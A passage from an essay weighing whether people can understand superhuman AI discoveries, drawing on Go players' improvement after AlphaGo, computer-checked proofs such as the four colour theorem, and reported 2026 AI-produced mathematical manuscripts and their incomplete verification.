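The evidence from Go covers far more players, and nobody filtered what they could learn. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other strong programs soon became available. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared professionals' play before and after this change in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to judge more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. If KataGo's best move gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gave 52 per cent, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

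The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before strong programs arrived, the first new move in a game was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was about 0.1 points worse.

Players might have simply memorised the programs' moves, but Shin and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that this was the whole explanation:

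- About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too.
- Play improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99 per cent of games had reached a new sequence by move 21.
- Players also responded better when an opponent was the first to depart from the program's preferred moves.

*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes it likely that the programs caused the improvement, which the timing alone does not prove. Go players in the Korean army who had no access to such a program did not improve significantly, unlike players who had access. The review also reports a study by Choi and colleagues in which players' gains levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

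People are still far behind the best Go programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had a rating above 3,900, while a later version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. A player rated 3,900 would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. But much of the program's advantage comes from calculation. Its developers rated the same network at 3,055 when it chose moves without searching ahead. Human play may therefore have levelled off because people's speed and memory are limited, which Deutsch accepts, rather than because there are ideas about Go that people can't form.

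### Four levels of understanding

A player can copy a winning move without knowing why it works, and a mathematician can similarly have a proof without knowing why it works. An easy theorem helps distinguish four levels of understanding. Adding consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 always gives a square number, as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

- **Checking** means establishing that the proof is valid, perhaps by running it through a computer program.
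- **Following** means seeing that each step leads to the next. The step here is that *n*² plus the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, equals (*n* + 1)².
- **Grasping why** means seeing what makes the theorem true. If you arrange dots in a square, the next odd number of dots fits exactly along two sides and makes a larger square.
- **Extending** means using the idea to find something new. Adding layers to three faces of a cube shows that 1 + 7 + 19 must be a cube, and it is 27.

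Deutsch's claim is mainly about the last two levels, because a person can follow every step of a proof, or carry out every step of a calculation, without understanding it.

### Proofs that people can check but not survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They supposed that some maps needed more than four, and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer confirmed that a map containing any of these could be coloured with four colours if a certain smaller map could. Four colours would be enough for any map smaller than the smallest exception, so they would be enough for the exception too, which is a contradiction.

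People can follow this strategy and work through any one arrangement by hand, but nobody can keep the whole proof in view and see that it works. Mathematicians have still made progress with it, though without finding a short reason why the theorem is true. In the 1990s a team reduced the list to 633 arrangements and found a faster method of colouring maps, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a computer could check from beginning to end.

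A proof from 2016 is much harder to survey. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied Pythagorean triples, sets of whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. They asked whether it is possible to colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

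Their computer divided the possible colourings into groups and ruled out every group, producing a proof of 200 terabytes. Someone reading 20 characters a second would need more than 300,000 years to finish it. Another program can check the proof, and a person can follow any small part of it. But the proof doesn't explain why the limit is 7,825 or indicate what would happen with three colours.

Neither proof suggests that there are concepts people cannot understand. Each small part is easy to understand, but there are too many parts for a person to work through. If there is a short explanation of why the limit is 7,825, neither people nor the computer that produced the proof has found it.

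### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 groups of results. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

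Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof. Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, so a person still has to confirm that this statement is the intended one. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a programmer mistakenly defined "prime" to mean "odd", Lean would accept a trivial proof. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

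OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. The company also corrected 14 others. Such mistakes are common in new mathematics, and Leech and colleagues consider the repairs normal.

Reading the manuscripts was often a bigger problem than finding errors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The ideas may have been very strange, or the solution may have been badly written.

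Experts have given the most attention to a proof related to prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function (every point where it equals zero), apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread out. One manuscript contains a claimed proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and a second proves a weaker limit of 11/12. Even the weaker limit would be a major advance, because mathematicians had never established a fixed limit below 1.

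Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people had also edited the zeta write-up, the 11/12 version, to make it easier to read. According to a Georgia Tech account relayed in kwnorton's newsletter *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Dunn said he believed this version was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. He thought it was too early to say whether it would help with the full Riemann hypothesis.

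Unpacking the proof took less than two weeks after the public release, which supports Deutsch's view. But the proof drew on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed, so it was an easier test than a proof built on entirely new concepts would have been.

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that the number theorist Dongryul Kim found that a result about the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, removed technical difficulties from his work. He didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. A mathematician who understood it might also be able to adapt its method to other problems.

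### A 17-million-line proof

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in November that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take more than six months to read at a line a second without stopping. A group of independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers, which accepted every step.

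Alpöge chose the approach, but said that Claude then "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that he warned his own summary of them might make no sense. So he can't yet explain the whole proof, although he helped produce it.

The number theorist Ana Caraiani called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people created, 72news.ru reports. If she is right, the proof may be strange only in how it combines familiar concepts. She also stressed that mathematicians need to know why a theorem is true, not just that it is true.

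### What remains unverified

At the end of November 2026, these results had different kinds of gap in their verification:

- **The October release:** A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The Hodge proof was among those still awaiting verification. kwnorton found no completed journal review of either zeta manuscript by 29 October.
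- **The Navier–Stokes problem:** OpenAI announced a solution to this problem about the flow of fluids in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result in November, but had not released a numerical certificate on which it depends.
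- **Yang–Mills theory:** OpenAI says its model has proved that this theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced that it is correct.
- **The Riemann hypothesis:** Hindustan Times says that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement matched the real problem. 72news.ru says that researchers verified the solution on 23 November, without saying what they checked. The mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct.

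The Navier–Stokes case in particular shows why a computer's check of a proof doesn't mean that people have followed it. A mathematician could spend months studying the paper when the computer had checked a different argument.

### How far people have got in each case

| Case | Checked | Followed | Grasped why | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's concepts | Against AlphaZero's own choices | Yes, in the examples | Partly, judging by comments | To about half the new puzzles |
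| Go after AlphaGo | Against KataGo's estimates | Probably | Probably in part | Yes, with better moves of players' own |
| Four colours | Yes | Strategy and any single case | Strategy only | Yes |
| Pythagorean triples | Yes | Small parts | No | No sign from this proof |
| Zeta manuscript (11/12) | Review continuing | Yes, by experts | Probably in part | Too early to say |
| Hodge result | Not yet | Unclear | Doubtful | Theorem useful, method unclear |
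| Riemann hypothesis | Every step, by computer | Not as a whole | Not yet | Not yet |

People don't always reach the levels in order. Go players got better even at moves they had never seen a program make, although they could not have calculated the exact chances of winning. Mathematicians may be nearly certain that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct long before any of them can explain it.

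### What would count as a permanent limit

It is too soon to conclude much from the failures to understand the 2026 proofs. If one mathematician spent a month studying each of the 722 October manuscripts, the work would take 60 years. Many experts can share the work, but OpenAI used computing equivalent to only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on the average result. Machines can therefore produce proofs faster than people can read them, even if people could understand every one.

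A long failure to understand a proof would be more informative. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a proof is permanently beyond people. If it isn't, suppose they have the same chance of coming to understand it each year, and that this takes 20 years on average. After two months without success, the chance that it is beyond them is still about 10 per cent. After 60 years it is 69 per cent. But nobody knows how long people should need to understand a proof unlike any they have seen. If the average were 200 years, the chance after 60 years would be only 13 per cent.

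A discovery may be hard to learn because its explanation is long, not because its concepts are difficult. The best evidence for a permanent limit on human understanding would therefore be a short explanation that machines could learn from but people could not. Suppose one AI system explained an idea in ten pages to a separately designed system, which then used it to solve new problems. If mathematicians studied the same pages and all the necessary background for decades, with plenty of computers and good teachers, and still could not use the idea, lack of speed and memory would be a less plausible explanation for their failure. The case for a limit would be stronger if they quickly learned other ideas that had taken the second system just as long to learn.

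Even then, Deutsch could reply that the teaching was bad or that someone might succeed tomorrow. A scientific explanation of the failure would be harder to dismiss. If neuroscientists could show that some feature of the brain prevents people from forming a particular type of concept, and predict which new concepts people would fail to learn, the claim that there is a limit would rest on more than a long run of failures.

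Evidence against a limit could come sooner. Researchers could repeat the AlphaZero experiment with concepts that clearly improve play but that other networks learned slowly or with difficulty. They could spend months teaching each concept, rather than the fixed time the grandmasters had, let players question the program, and include a comparison group. If people kept learning such concepts, and learned to extend unfamiliar proofs as well as check them, the next concept would be less likely to be beyond them. Even many successes couldn't establish Deutsch's claim, because it covers every possible explanation and a single well-explained failure could refute it.
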